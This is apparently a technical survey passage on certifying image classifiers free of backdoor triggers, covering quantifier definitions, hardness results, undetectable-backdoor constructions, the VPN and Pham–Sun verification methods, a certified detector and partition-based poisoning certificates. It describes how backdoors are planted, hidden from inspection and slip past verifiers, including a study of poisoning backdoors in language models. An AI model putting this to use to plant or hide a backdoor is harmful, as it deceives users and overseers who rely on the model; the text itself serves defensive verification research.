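Most of the certificates described so far concern changes to one input at a time, so they do not rule out a hidden trigger, a single pattern that makes a network assign many different inputs to a class chosen by an attacker. In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues (2022) trained a network with such a trigger. It classified 97.8% of handwritten digits correctly, but labelled 99.0% of them as 7 when a small white square covered the bottom right corner of the image.

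### Three statements

Write x[τ] for the image x after the pattern τ has overwritten a fixed set of pixels, called the patch. Three properties that are easy to confuse then look like this:

| Property | Statement | What stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Local robustness at x | For all x′ close to x: class(x′) = class(x) | The network and the input |
| A trigger for a set of inputs A | There is a τ such that, for all x in A: class(x[τ]) = target | The network, the patch and the target class |
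| No effect from tampering with training data | For all datasets D′ within the attacker's budget: the network trained on D′ gives x the same class as the network trained on D | The training procedure and the input |

The order of the two quantifiers in the middle statement matters. "There is" comes first, so the attacker has to choose one pattern before seeing which input it will be applied to. Proving that no trigger exists means proving that for every pattern τ, there is some input x in A that τ fails to send to the target. This x may be different for each τ.

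The statement about training data covers many possible datasets, each of which produces a different network, so examining one finished network cannot settle it. Sun and colleagues call a network "poisoning free" when it has no trigger, but their proof covers only the finished network, not how it was made. A network can have a trigger even if nobody tampered with its data. In *Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations*, Zeng, Shi and colleagues (2023) distinguish backdoors from universal adversarial attacks, which search a finished network for one change that fools it on most inputs. Pham and Sun (2022) point out in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* that an attacker can also plant a backdoor by editing the weights directly.

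### One background pixel and one patch pixel

A network with two inputs is enough to separate these properties. The background u and the patch pixel t both lie between 0 and 1, and the network returns the target class when this score is positive:

0.2 − |t − u| = 0.2 − ReLU(t − u) − ReLU(u − t)

Otherwise it returns the normal class. Consider two inputs with t = 0.5, one with the background u = 0.1 and the other with u = 0.9. The network gives both of them the normal class. Here is what happens when an attacker overwrites t:

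| New value of t | Class for u = 0.1 | Class for u = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Target | Normal |
| 0.5 | Normal | Normal |
| 0.9 | Normal | Target |

The network classifies the first input as the target whenever t is below 0.3, and the second whenever t is above 0.7, so neither input is robust to changes in the patch. But t can't be both below 0.3 and above 0.7, so the pair has no trigger.

Every background has a patch value that works, t = u, but no single value works for every background. Wurm treats the claim that each input has its own damaging change as a separate problem, called universal vulnerability.

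A verifier that checks the two inputs separately will find a violation for each and can conclude nothing about the pair. Banerjee and Singh (2024), in *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement*, make this point in general: if two inputs each have a damaging change but share none, checking them one at a time can never prove that they share none. The proof has to consider them together. In the example, an input keeps its normal class when |t − u| − 0.2 is at least 0, and two linear bounds are enough:

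- For u = 0.1: |t − 0.1| − 0.2 ≥ t − 0.3
- For u = 0.9: |t − 0.9| − 0.2 ≥ 0.7 − t

Either right-hand side can be negative, so neither bound alone proves that its input keeps its normal class. But they add up to 0.4 for every t, so at least one of them is always 0.2 or more, and that input keeps its normal class. Banerjee and Singh's verifier finds such combinations automatically by weighting each input's bound and adjusting the free slopes of the linear bounds for all the inputs together, whereas α-CROWN adjusts them for one input.

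Whether a trigger exists also depends on how often it has to work. In the example network, t = 0.5 sends every background u between 0.3 and 0.7 to the target. If u is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, that is 40% of backgrounds, and no value of t does better, so the network has a trigger if the required success rate is 40% but not if it is 41%. Real attacks rarely work every time, so Pham and Sun define a trigger by its success rate on a chosen test set, and Sun and colleagues allow a fixed number of misses.

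The same network can illustrate tampering with training data. Suppose the network learns its threshold of 0.2 from training data, and an attacker who controls 1% of that data could move the threshold anywhere between 0.18 and 0.22. The input u = 0.1, t = 0.5 has |t − u| = 0.4, so it keeps its normal class whichever threshold in that range the attacker causes. But the network still assigns it to the target class if someone overwrites t with 0.1, because |t − u| is then 0.

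### What a robustness certificate says about triggers

The usual robustness certificate covers changes to every pixel, but only small ones, so it does not cover a trigger, which changes a few pixels a lot. In the example, the network is robust at u = 0.1, t = 0.5 when both numbers may change by up to 0.1, because |t − u| stays at 0.2 or above. The certificate is correct, but it does not cover the change from t = 0.5 to t = 0.1.

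The gap is just as wide for images. A handwritten digit might have 28 × 28 pixels, each with a value from 0 to 1, and the trigger might be a patch of 3 × 3 pixels. A certificate for ε = 0.1 covers changes of up to 0.1 in all 784 pixels, while the patch can turn nine pixels from black to white. The certificate does not cover the patched image, even though the patch's Euclidean distance of 3 is close to the largest the certificate covers, 2.8. A Euclidean certificate with a radius of 3 would cover it, but that radius is larger than any in the earlier example of randomised smoothing.

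A certificate rules out triggers that fall within the set of changes it covers. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* (2020) notes this but warns that the guarantee does not extend to changes measured in another way, or to physical and semantic backdoors, whose triggers are objects or natural features of a scene.

A verifier can rule out a trigger in a patch by proving robustness to that patch. If it proves, for one image outside the target class, that no contents of the patch can change the image's class, then no pattern in the patch can send every image to the target class. If it proves this robustness for 200 out of 1,000 such images, any trigger in the patch succeeds on at most 80% of them. The proof has to be repeated for each possible position of the patch, and a 3 × 3 patch has 676 positions in a 28 × 28 image.

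A network with no trigger can still fail this test, as the u and t example shows, because robustness to the patch is a stronger property than the absence of a trigger.

### Classifiers built to withstand patches

Some defences certify robustness to a patch with any contents at any position, up to a given size. Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, describe a common design that hides parts of the image behind masks. In outline, it works as follows:

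1. Choose a set of masks such that every possible patch lies completely under at least one of them.
2. Certify a clean image if the network gives it the right class under every pair of masks.
3. At run time, look for a mask under which the class stays the same whichever second mask is added, and return that class.

Suppose an attacker puts a patch on a certified image. The mask that covers the patch removes all the tampering, so it passes the test in step 3 with the right class. A mask that misses the patch may give a wrong class at first, but one of the second masks covers the patch and restores the right class, so the wrong class fails the test.

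These results are for ImageNet photographs of 224 × 224 pixels. PatchCURE and MRCert use masks, and VOT combines predictions from many partial views of the image.

| Defence | Standard accuracy | Certified, patch of 16 × 16 | Certified, patch of 32 × 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCURE | 81.4–81.6% | 63.5% | 53.4% |
| MRCert | 81.3% | 57.8% | 39.5% |
| VOT | 71.4% | 50.9% | 41.2% |

The larger patch covers about 2% of the image. MRCert gives up some certified accuracy compared with PatchCURE so that it can also certify images that already contain a harmful patch, which PatchCURE cannot do. This matters in deployment because nobody knows whether an incoming image is clean. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) studies a weaker guarantee called certified detection, which guarantees a warning for every harmful patched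 version of a certified image but does not guarantee the correct class.

With PatchCURE, no 16 × 16 patch can make the classifier wrong on more than 36.5% of the test images, including those it misclassifies without a patch. A trigger of this size with a 90% success rate is therefore impossible on this test set. But the certificate applies to the complete defence, including the masks, and no longer holds if someone removes them to save time. The network inside the defence may still have a backdoor, because the defence covers the trigger without testing whether the network would respond to it.

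### Finite sets of test images

Suppose a tester has n images and wants to know whether one pattern sends all of them to the target. The tester can make n copies of the network, one for each image. In each copy the background pixels are constants, and all the copies share the same variables for the patch. The question whether every copy can return the target at once is an ordinary verification query about one large network. For the two inputs in the example, it is:

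0.2 − |t − 0.1| > 0 and 0.2 − |t − 0.9| > 0

Both conditions contain the same t, and the answer is UNSAT. If the tester used a separate variable for each copy, the answer would be SAT, with t₁ = 0.1 and t₂ = 0.9.

To allow the trigger to fail on some images, the query needs an extra true-or-false variable for each image to record whether the trigger works on it, and a limit on the number of failures.

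This query is in NP, like the search for a robustness violation. Pixels normally take one of 256 values, so the pattern is short evidence that anyone can check by stamping it on the images and running the network. The difficulty is the size of the encoding. Banerjee and Singh note that an exact mixed-integer encoding may need a binary variable for every ReLU in every copy of the network, with one copy per image. For a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and 100 test images, that is up to 480,400 binary variables, although a small patch leaves many neurons stable, and these don't need one.

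An UNSAT answer covers only the images in the query, and a pattern that fails on them might work on others. Zeng and colleagues show how to extend such a result to the population the images come from. Their verifier computes a lower bound on the network's accuracy on a random sample when the same change, of at most ε per pixel, is applied to every image. By their formula, with 95% confidence, accuracy on the population under any such change is at most about 4 percentage points below this bound for a sample of 1,000 images, and at most about 13 points below it for a sample of 100.

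This margin does not need to grow with the number of possible changes. One of those changes does the most damage to the population, and because the sample is random, that change probably does about as much damage to the sample. The lower bound already allows for every change, including this one.

### Triggers for a whole region of inputs

A specification can instead require the trigger to work on every input in a region, such as every setting of the background pixels. A finite list of copies cannot represent this requirement, because the region contains infinitely many inputs.

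A proof that no trigger works on every possible image is not necessarily more useful than a proof for a test set, because it doesn't rule out a pattern that works on every photograph but fails on one image of random noise. A success rate on a test set describes most real attacks better. But requiring a trigger to work on every image shows most clearly how searching for a trigger differs from searching for an adversarial example.

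Wurm proved that this version is Σ₂ᵖ-complete when each patch pixel takes values from a finite list. The answer to a Σ₂ᵖ problem is "yes" if there is a short string that passes a quick check when paired with every possible second short string. Σ₂ᵖ is one level above NP and co-NP in the polynomial hierarchy, where each level adds one more switch between "there is" and "for all".

For one half of the proof, the trigger can serve as the first string because it is a list of pixel values. Checking that it works on the whole region is an ordinary verification query, which is in co-NP.

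The other half reuses the network that counts satisfied clauses. It starts from a formula whose variables form two groups and asks whether some setting of the first group makes the formula impossible to satisfy, whatever the second group does. This question is known to be Σ₂ᵖ-complete. Wurm translates it as follows:

1. Build the clause-counting network for the formula, with m clauses.
2. Make the variables in the first group patch pixels, which can be only 0 or 1, and those in the second group background pixels, which can be any real numbers.
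3. Return the target class when the count is below m − ½.

If a setting of the patch makes the formula unsatisfiable, the count never exceeds m − 1, so the network classifies every background as the target and the setting is a trigger. If the formula can still be satisfied, any background that satisfies it brings the count to m and is not classified as the target, so the setting is not a trigger.

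A formula with one patch pixel p and one background pixel q shows how this works:

(p or q) and (p or not q)

When p = 0, the two clauses can't both be satisfied, because q would have to be both true and false. The count is therefore at most 1 for every background, which is below the threshold of 1.5, so p = 0 is a trigger.

### Why a robustness verifier is not enough

One could look for a trigger by running a robustness-style query for each possible pattern. A 3 × 3 greyscale patch with 256 levels per pixel has 2⁷² possible patterns, or about 5 × 10²¹. At a million queries per second, checking them all would take about 150 million years.

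Wurm's theorem implies that no choice of queries can always avoid a search of this kind unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. If a polynomial number of calls to a robustness verifier could settle every trigger question, all higher levels of the hierarchy would be no harder than the problems solvable with that number of calls, which most theorists think unlikely. Wurm notes that practical scanners such as Neural Cleanse run a heuristic search for patterns around an inner test, as one would expect from the theorem.

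Like the other hardness results, this one concerns the worst case, and it applies when the patch can grow with the network. If the patch always has nine pixels, the number of possible patterns is a constant, 2⁷², and trying them all technically takes a polynomial number of queries. The theorem therefore gives no running time for checking a 3 × 3 patch on a particular trained network, which may be much easier than the worst case.

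### Continuous trigger values

Many scanners let patch pixels take any real value so that they can search by gradient steps. This can create triggers that the original problem does not have. Consider another formula:

(p or q) and (not p or not q)

The threshold is again 1.5.

| Patch value p | Best background q | Highest count | Is p a trigger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | No |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | No |
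| ½ | 0 or 1 | 1 | Yes |

In the clause-counting network, an input of ½ gives both "p" and "not p" the value 0. The patch then contributes nothing to either clause, and the background can satisfy only one of them. An attacker who may choose ½ can therefore leave a variable undecided, which is impossible in the logical formula, so the translation from formulas to networks fails. The continuous problem is no harder than Σ₂ᵖ, but Wurm leaves open whether it is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete.

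Wurm suggests this might explain why gradient-based scanners often report "triggers" that nobody planted. The explanation is less convincing for ordinary images than for black-and-white ones. With 256 levels, a pixel can take the value 127/255, which is so close to ½ that the highest count is 1.004. That value therefore gives a real trigger for the network in the table, rather than a product of the continuous search. The hardness result still holds with 256 levels, because one can make the patch literals jump from 0 to 1 between 127/255 and 128/255, so that every permitted value counts as true or false.

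### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

Wurm's theorem leaves open whether an attacker can deliberately produce a network whose backdoor is hard to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that this is possible under standard cryptographic assumptions. For example, a company that trains a classifier to automate a bank's loan decisions could keep a secret key that lets it change any application slightly so that the classifier approves it.

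One version of the result applies to any classifier and hides the backdoor from people who can only run the classifier. Without the key, no efficient program can find even one input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the original. A stronger version, for two simple learning methods, hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data.

This backdoor is a failure of local robustness, since every input has a slightly changed version that the classifier gets wrong. It is not a trigger in the sense used above, because the change depends on the input as well as the key. A proof that no single pattern works on every input would therefore not rule out this backdoor.

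Goldwasser and colleagues therefore describe their result as an obstacle to certifying robustness. A sound verifier never certifies an input that has such a changed version nearby. If an efficient, sound verifier often certified honestly trained networks at that input, its answers would distinguish them from backdoored ones, which is impossible if the backdoor is undetectable. So if a training method allows undetectable backdoors of this kind, an efficient and sound verifier must almost always fail to certify the method's honestly trained networks too, even if they are perfectly robust.

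The same argument supports certified training. If quick interval bounds often certify networks trained by some method for changes of up to ε, that method cannot have an undetectable backdoor that works on every input through changes of that size. This does not rule out an undetectable backdoor that uses larger changes.

The results of Wurm and of Goldwasser and colleagues do not imply each other. A problem can be Σ₂ᵖ-complete because of a few contrived networks, even if every backdoor that an attacker knows how to plant is easy to find. Conversely, the difficulty of detecting a planted backdoor does not show that the general problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. The undetectability proofs also depend on a cryptographic assumption, which Wurm's classification does not require.

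Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, found a limit on what attackers can hide when they can influence a network only through the labels of its training examples. The training has to teach the network a rule for which inputs count as triggers, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and obtain a copy of the rule. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together when the rule was easy to learn, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

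Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this limit because their attacker does not have to act through the labels. Kaneko's result also concerns reconstructing a rule from examples, not detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender needs a representative set of inputs already marked as triggers or non-triggers, but someone inspecting an unfamiliar network usually has no known triggers.

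## Methods that certify a network free of triggers

A trigger-free certificate is a proof that a finished network has no trigger of a stated shape and success rate. Two methods from 2022 try to provide one for image classifiers. Both look for a small patch that overwrites the same pixels in every image. VPN, by Sun and colleagues, sends many narrow queries to an ordinary verifier. Pham and Sun instead bound the network's outputs on several images at once and combine the results statistically.

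### How VPN searches

VPN takes a network, a finite test set T of correctly classified images, a patch size and a number k of permitted misses. It counts a pattern as a trigger if stamping it at one position gives the same label to all but at most k images in T. The search works as follows:

1. Choose an image from T, a position for the patch and a label.
2. Treat the pixels in the patch as unknowns, keep the other pixels fixed, and ask a verifier for patch values that give this image the label.
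3. If no such values exist, move on to the next label or position.
4. If the verifier returns values, stamp them on every image in T. If at most k images miss the label, report a trigger.
5. Otherwise, forbid this exact list of values and return to step 2.
6. When every position and label has failed for an image, add one to a counter. Once the counter exceeds k, report that the network is "poisoning free".

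The search can stop after k + 1 images because a trigger may fail on at most k images in T. Suppose T has 16 images and k is 3. A trigger then works on at least one of any four images, and a complete search starting from that image would find it. If complete searches from four images find nothing, no trigger exists, and the other twelve need no search. In the simplest case, no patch contents can make the network mislabel any of the four images.

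Even small images require many queries. Sun and colleagues give the size of their digit images as 24 × 24, so a 3 × 3 patch fits in 22 × 22 = 484 positions. With ten labels, that makes 4,840 combinations per image, and each may need many calls to the verifier. They allowed up to 1,800 seconds per combination, so one image could take as long as 101 days on a single processor.

### The triggers VPN found

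Sun and colleagues planted triggers in four digit classifiers and two traffic-sign classifiers by tampering with their training data. They ran VPN on the two smallest digit networks, which had ten layers of 10 or 20 neurons, using 16 images and the SMT-based verifier Marabou. They also tested the resulting patterns on the other digit networks, which were trained on data with the same trigger. The table shows the share of images that each pattern caused the networks to classify as 7.

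| Pattern | Ten layers of 10 | Ten layers of 20 | Convolutional, 75,242 parameters | Convolutional, 746,138 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95.7% (source) | 85.8% | 57.9% | 39.9% |
| B | 96.7% (source) | 94.0% | 74.5% | 68.6% |
| C | 96.7% (source) | 93.7% | 64.4% | 80.1% |
| D | 97.3% | 94.7% (source) | 70.2% | 81.1% |

The planted white square worked on at least about 99% of images in all four networks. VPN's patterns sometimes differed from it in pixel values or even position, so a pattern VPN finds may not match what the attacker planted.

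Marabou could not handle the traffic-sign networks, so Sun and colleagues used nnenum, a verifier based on star sets. nnenum took 5,108 seconds to find a pattern that made the smaller network label just over 30% of the signs "turn right", one of 43 classes. The planted trigger, a Firefox logo, worked on every sign. On the larger network, the pattern nnenum found worked on 60% of signs.

These experiments show that a verifier can help find triggers in small networks, but none of the reported results is a completed proof that a network has no trigger.

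### Why "poisoning free" may be false

VPN's argument depends on k + 1 complete searches, but the published algorithm also counts incomplete ones. A search that runs out of time returns "invalid", the same answer as when the verifier has proved that no values work. VPN then adds the image to its count, so with a short enough time limit it would declare any network free of poisoning.

Step 5 makes timeouts likely because it forbids only one list of values at a time. The two-input network from earlier returns the target class when the patch pixel t is within 0.2 of the background u. Suppose k is 0 and T contains two images, with backgrounds 0.1 and 0.45. Both start with t = 0.9, so both have the normal class. Any t between 0.25 and 0.3 sends both to the target class. But VPN begins with the first image alone, for which every t below 0.3 works. The verifier might return 0.1, then 0.11, then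 0.111 and so on, never reaching 0.25. When time runs out, VPN reports that the network has no trigger, although t = 0.27 is one.

Limiting pixels to 256 values makes the number of patterns finite, but there are still far too many to check them all. A better algorithm would exclude a whole region of patterns after each failure, or put several images into the same query.

Another problem arises when the label in step 1 is the image's own class. The network already labels an unmodified image of a 7 as 7, so the verifier cannot return UNSAT until VPN has excluded every patch that leaves that label unchanged. The published loop includes this case for every image. VPN could avoid it by using only images from other classes for each label and requiring k + 1 of those to resist. It would also have to return "unknown" after a timeout.

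The experiments used k = 15 with 16 images, so a pattern counted as a trigger if it worked on just one image. A network would therefore pass only if no patch worked on any of the 16. The label change that makes a network fail might even be correct. *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models* points out that adding a horizontal line to the top of a handwritten 1 should change its classification. The patterns in the table are real triggers, because Sun and colleagues later measured their success on many more images, but the search did not require that test.

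For networks too large to verify, Sun and colleagues propose training a small substitute on the same data and searching that instead. This is a reasonable way to find triggers, since anyone can test a pattern from the substitute on the original network. It cannot prove that the original has none, because two networks trained on the same data can respond to different patterns. They suggest that a theory of how attacks transfer between networks could supply conditions under which a proof about the substitute also holds for the original, but they do not derive any. They also mention replacing the large network with an abstraction that contains all its behaviour, which would give a valid proof if the abstraction were tight enough.

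### Checking a group of images together

Pham and Sun avoid the one-pattern-at-a-time search by giving several images the same unknown patch. For one target label and a group of K images, their method works as follows:

1. Choose a position and let each patch pixel take any value from 0 to 1.
2. For each image, use DeepPoly's linear bounds to derive conditions that the patch must satisfy to give the image the target label.
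3. If the bounds for one image show that no patch can do this, move to the next position without checking the remaining images.
4. Otherwise, combine the conditions for all K images and ask a solver whether one patch can satisfy them.
5. If the solver finds no contradiction, search for an actual trigger by gradually changing the patch to raise the target's score on all the images.

If steps 3 and 4 rule out every position, the method returns "safe", which means no pattern of this shape works on the whole group. The linear bounds include every real behaviour of the network, so this answer is a proof. If the bounds are too loose, the solver may return a pattern that does not work on the real network. The method then returns "unknown" unless step 5 finds a real trigger.

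In the two-input network, the background 0.1 requires t < 0.3 and the background 0.9 requires t > 0.7. The solver detects this contradiction immediately, while VPN would keep excluding values below 0.3 one by one.

Pham and Sun applied this procedure to 51 digit classifiers trained on clean data. Forty-five had three to five hidden layers of 10 to 50 neurons, and the other six were larger, including three convolutional networks and one with layers of 1,024 neurons. They tested all ten target labels with the first 100 test images, except those that the network misclassified or already gave the target label. The method returned "safe" for 455 of the 510 combinations of network and label, or 89%. It succeeded on all six larger networks, which took between 6 minutes and 4 hours each on a 16-core machine. It succeeded least often on networks with tanh activations, probably because the linear bounds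 are looser there.

This guarantee excludes only patterns that work on every image in the group, so it is weaker than the 89% might suggest. A trigger with a 95% success rate would miss at least one of 80 random images about 98% of the time, so a network with such a trigger would usually pass. Checking more images in one group makes it easier to prove a network safe, but the proof then rules out fewer imperfect triggers.

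### Sampling many small groups

To cover triggers that sometimes fail, Pham and Sun draw many small groups of images at random. If some trigger works on at least 90% of images, it works on every image in a group of five with probability at least 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the method should return "safe" for at most 41% of groups. If it returns "safe" for well over 41%, a trigger with that success rate is unlikely to exist.

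A sequential probability ratio test determines when there is enough evidence. For groups of five and a success rate of 90%, it compares the hypothesis that 42% of groups have no shared trigger with the hypothesis that 40% have none. Each "safe" answer multiplies the odds in favour of the 42% hypothesis by 1.05, and every other answer multiplies them by 0.967. The test certifies the label if the odds reach 99 to 1, and stops without certifying it if they fall to 1 to 99. It also stops if the search finds a trigger that reaches the required success rate on the test set.

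In an example with three hidden layers of 10 neurons, six of the ten labels passed after 95 rounds. This is the minimum, because 1.05 must be raised to the 95th power to exceed 99. Label 2 took 188 rounds and, by the same formula, 55 of them did not end in "safe".

Reaching a higher certainty about weak triggers takes more rounds, and the formula gives the smallest number needed. The times below are averages over the ten target labels.

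| Images per group | Success rate to rule out | Smallest number of rounds | Time, three ReLU layers of 10 | Time, five ReLU layers of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 95 | 32 minutes | 5.7 hours |
| 10 | 90% | 150 | 47 minutes | 8.2 hours |
| 5 | 80% | 155 | 56 minutes | 9.2 hours |
| 10 | 80% | 206 | 69 minutes | 10 hours (the limit) |

The method did best in the first setting, where it certified 39 of the 40 combinations of label and network for two ReLU and two sigmoid networks. It did worse on the two tanh networks, and verification of the larger one reached the 10-hour limit in every setting. Pham and Sun did not run the sampling test on their convolutional networks because the test may repeat the group check hundreds of times.

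The certificate has a stated chance of error, as randomised smoothing does. Pham and Sun set both of the test's error limits to 1%, but those limits apply only outside the gap between the two hypotheses. A trigger that works on exactly 90% of images falls in the middle of that gap. In the worst case, the test would pass a network with such a trigger about half the time, unless the search found the trigger first. The 1% limit holds fully for triggers that work on about 90.3% of images or more. A user could remove this small difference by testing for a slightly lower rate than the one that matters.

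The method also found planted triggers. Pham and Sun trained 45 new networks with a white square stamped on 20% of the training images, and in 33 of them the backdoor worked on at least 80% of the remaining test images. Their search recovered the exact white square in all 33, taking 50 seconds on average. They had made the search easier by keeping only test images on which the square worked, so a trigger that worked on every image always existed.

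### Faint patterns across the whole image

Later methods have mostly studied a different class of trigger, a faint pattern added to every pixel. To bound accuracy under one such pattern of at most ε per pixel, Zeng and colleagues start with linear bound propagation. For each image and each wrong class, it gives an inequality of this form:

lead of the correct class ≥ a·δ + b

The added pattern δ is the same for every image, while a and b differ between images. A mixed-integer solver searches for the δ that leaves the fewest images with a guaranteed positive lead. For 100 images and ten classes, the programme needs about 1,000 binary variables regardless of the network's size, because the bounds already account for the neurons.

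The table compares this with checking each image separately. Each percentage is the share of 100 random images that the method certified, averaged over three runs.

| Network | ε | Separately | Shared pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, small convolutional | 8/255 | 52.3% | 63.3% |
| Digits, four-layer convolutional | 8/255 | 40.7% | 52.0% |
| Digits, four-layer convolutional, trained on attacks | 32/255 | 54.3% | 67.0% |
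| Digits, large convolutional, trained on attacks | 32/255 | 0% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, smaller residual network | 3/255 | 28.7% | 33.0% |
| CIFAR-10, larger residual network | 3/255 | 0% | 0% |

Accounting for the shared pattern raises certified accuracy by up to 13 percentage points, but it doesn't help when the linear bounds are too loose to certify any image. For the four-layer digit classifier, a sample of 1,000 images showed with 90% confidence that accuracy on the whole population stays above 84.7% under any shared pattern within a limit of 6/255.

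We learn little from this about an ordinary patch, which can turn a black pixel white. Zeng and colleagues planted one trigger that changed pixels by at most 5/255 and another that changed them by up to 255/255. As ε grew, certified accuracy dropped earlier for the network with the faint trigger than for a clean network. The network with the strong trigger had results similar to the clean network's, because the bounds had become useless long before ε reached 255/255.

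They then tried a diagnostic that proves nothing about the original network. When they trained on attacks with the suspect data, the certified share was unusually high for the attacker's target class, and it rose with the amount of poisoned data. The diagnostic can point to a suspicious class, but it requires access to the training data.

Banerjee and Singh tightened the bounds by linking the copies of the network at every layer, whereas earlier work had linked only their inputs. Later verifiers also split neurons in several copies at once, but they still do not scale to networks trained on ImageNet. *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations* (2024) instead trains networks to resist shared changes.

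### A detector with a guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, designed a test that is certain to raise an alarm for triggers of a particular kind. It needs only the network's outputs and a small set of clean images, and works as follows:

1. Take one correctly classified image from each class and add random Gaussian noise to it many times.
2. Record how often the network returns each class for each image, then average these frequencies over the images.
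3. Take the largest average as the network's score.
4. Train several clean networks on the small image set, compute their scores, and raise an alarm if the suspect network's score is unusually high by comparison.

In a clean network with ten classes, each noisy image should usually keep its own class, so the score is close to 0.1. If a backdoor sends 40% of the noisy copies of the nine other images to the target class, the average for that class is (9 × 0.4 + 1)/10 = 0.46.

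A trigger has this effect if it is small and resists noise. The region around each stamped image belongs to the target class, and part of it lies close to the clean image. By the same mathematics as randomised smoothing, an alarm is guaranteed if:

size of trigger < σ(Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(s))

A trigger's size is the largest Euclidean distance between a sampled image and its stamped version. σ is the standard deviation of the noise, s is the score above which the method raises an alarm, and π is the lowest probability, over the sampled images, that the network assigns the target label to a stamped image after noise is added. For σ = 0.5, π = 0.95 and s = 0.4, the size limit is 0.95. A 3 × 3 patch that turns black pixels white has size 3, so the guarantee does not cover it.

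Xiang and colleagues tested triggers of size up to 0.75 with success rates above 90%. "Guaranteed" below is the share of attacks that met the condition.

| Images | Attacks detected | Guaranteed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 100% | 84% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 72% | 40% | 10% |

These include harder classification tasks than the digit recognition in the Pham and Sun study. The guarantee also covers triggers that change from image to image, because it limits only the trigger's size and resistance to noise. If the detector raises no alarm, no trigger that meets the condition exists for the sampled images, apart from error in estimating the probabilities. An alarm is only statistical evidence of a trigger. The limit on false alarms assumes that a properly trained clean network tends to score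 no higher than the comparison networks, which were trained on less data.

*Cert-SSB* (2025) notes that deterministic methods have trouble with large networks and that smoothing has worked on datasets as large as ImageNet. The smoothing methods it describes guarantee that a prediction stays the same whether the network learned from clean or backdoored data, which is different from certifying that the network is free of triggers.

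### What a pass covers

A pass from Pham and Sun's method applies to one patch shape, one target label and one required success rate. The test tries every position, but the trigger must appear at the same position in every image, so a sticker that moves with a road sign is outside its scope. Pham and Sun describe how to adapt the method to several other triggers, though they did not test these versions:

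| Trigger | Change needed |
|---|---|
| Works only on images of one class, such as one person's face | Sample only images from that class |
| Causes any wrong label instead of a chosen one | Allow every wrong label, which makes the constraints harder to solve |
| Blends with the image at a known strength | Replace overwriting by the blending formula, which is also linear |
| Covers the whole image | None, but the bounds will probably be too loose |
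| Imitates a reflection | A model of where the reflection falls, which is hard to write down |

They also suggest covering an irregular trigger with a larger square and say that the result would remain sound, but it may not if all the images must share the contents of the square. Suppose a network returns the target label when pixel p is white and pixel q equals pixel r. In one image q and r are both black, and in another both are white. Turning p white works on both images. But a pattern that also overwrites q gives it the same value in both images, so q matches r in only one of them. The larger patch would therefore pass verification even though a one-pixel trigger exists. The suggestion does work when the proof shows, for enough images separately, that no contents of the larger patch can produce the target label.

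For the same reason, certifying a network against 3 × 3 patches does not automatically certify it against smaller ones. Networks that depend on such exact matches between pixels may be rare in practice, but a certificate has to specify the shapes it covers. Physical and semantic triggers, such as a particular kind of car, have no fixed set of pixels and would need a different specification.

### What a fail shows

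Networks can have triggers that nobody planted. Sun and colleagues trained four digit classifiers on clean data and used VPN to find a pattern that made the smallest one label 57.3% of images as 2. The same pattern worked on 68.2% of images in the network with layers of 20 neurons. About a tenth of handwritten digits in such a dataset are 2s. Pham and Sun found patterns for the labels 2 and 5 that worked on at least 80% of images in a clean tanh network with three layers of 10 neurons. They suggest these are universal adversarial perturbations, which exploit weaknesses that a network acquires in ordinary training.

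So a fail shows that the network has a usable weakness, but not that anyone tampered with the data. The owner should still fix it, because an attacker can use a natural trigger as easily as a planted one. Retraining on carefully checked data might not help if the original data was clean. Pham and Sun recommend robust training instead.

How well a trigger transfers to other networks may be a clue to where it came from. The patterns from the poisoned digit networks also worked on convolutional networks trained on the same data, while the pattern from the clean network did not. Sun and colleagues think a natural trigger depends more on the network's structure. The evidence is thin because it comes from a few small networks, and the clean network's pattern did transfer between the two fully connected ones.

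A pass does not show that the training data was clean either. The attack failed to produce a working backdoor in 12 of the 45 networks that Pham and Sun trained on tampered data. Some of the 12 gave every image the target label, and in the others the white square succeeded on fewer than 80% of the images. A test for triggers that succeed on at least 80% of images could correctly pass the networks in this second group, even though an attacker had altered a fifth of their training images.

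## Certificates that cover changes to the training data

A training-data certificate guarantees that no tampering within a stated budget could have changed a particular prediction of the trained model, but not that the data was clean.

The budget might be a number of flipped labels, a number of added or removed examples, or a limit on how far each training image may change. With budgets like these, the guarantee also applies if someone has already tampered with the dataset. If the unknown clean version is within the budget, it would have led to the same prediction, so the owner doesn't need a clean copy.

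Nobody can work out such a certificate from the finished weights alone. The same weights could come from a procedure that ignores its data and always returns them, in which case tampering has no effect, or from one that reaches them only because of one mislabelled example. So the people who train the network have to produce the certificate, or give someone else the data and a full description of the training.

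### Splitting the data and voting

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, changed the training procedure so that each example can influence only a small part of the result. Their method works as follows:

1. Assign each training example to one of k groups by a fixed rule that depends only on that example, such as the sum of its pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each group, with a fixed random seed and a fixed order of examples.
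3. Classify an input by letting all k models vote. In a tie, the class that comes first in a fixed list wins.

Adding or removing an example changes one group, so it affects one model. At worst that model switches its vote from the winner to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by 2. A lead of g votes therefore withstands about g/2 changes.

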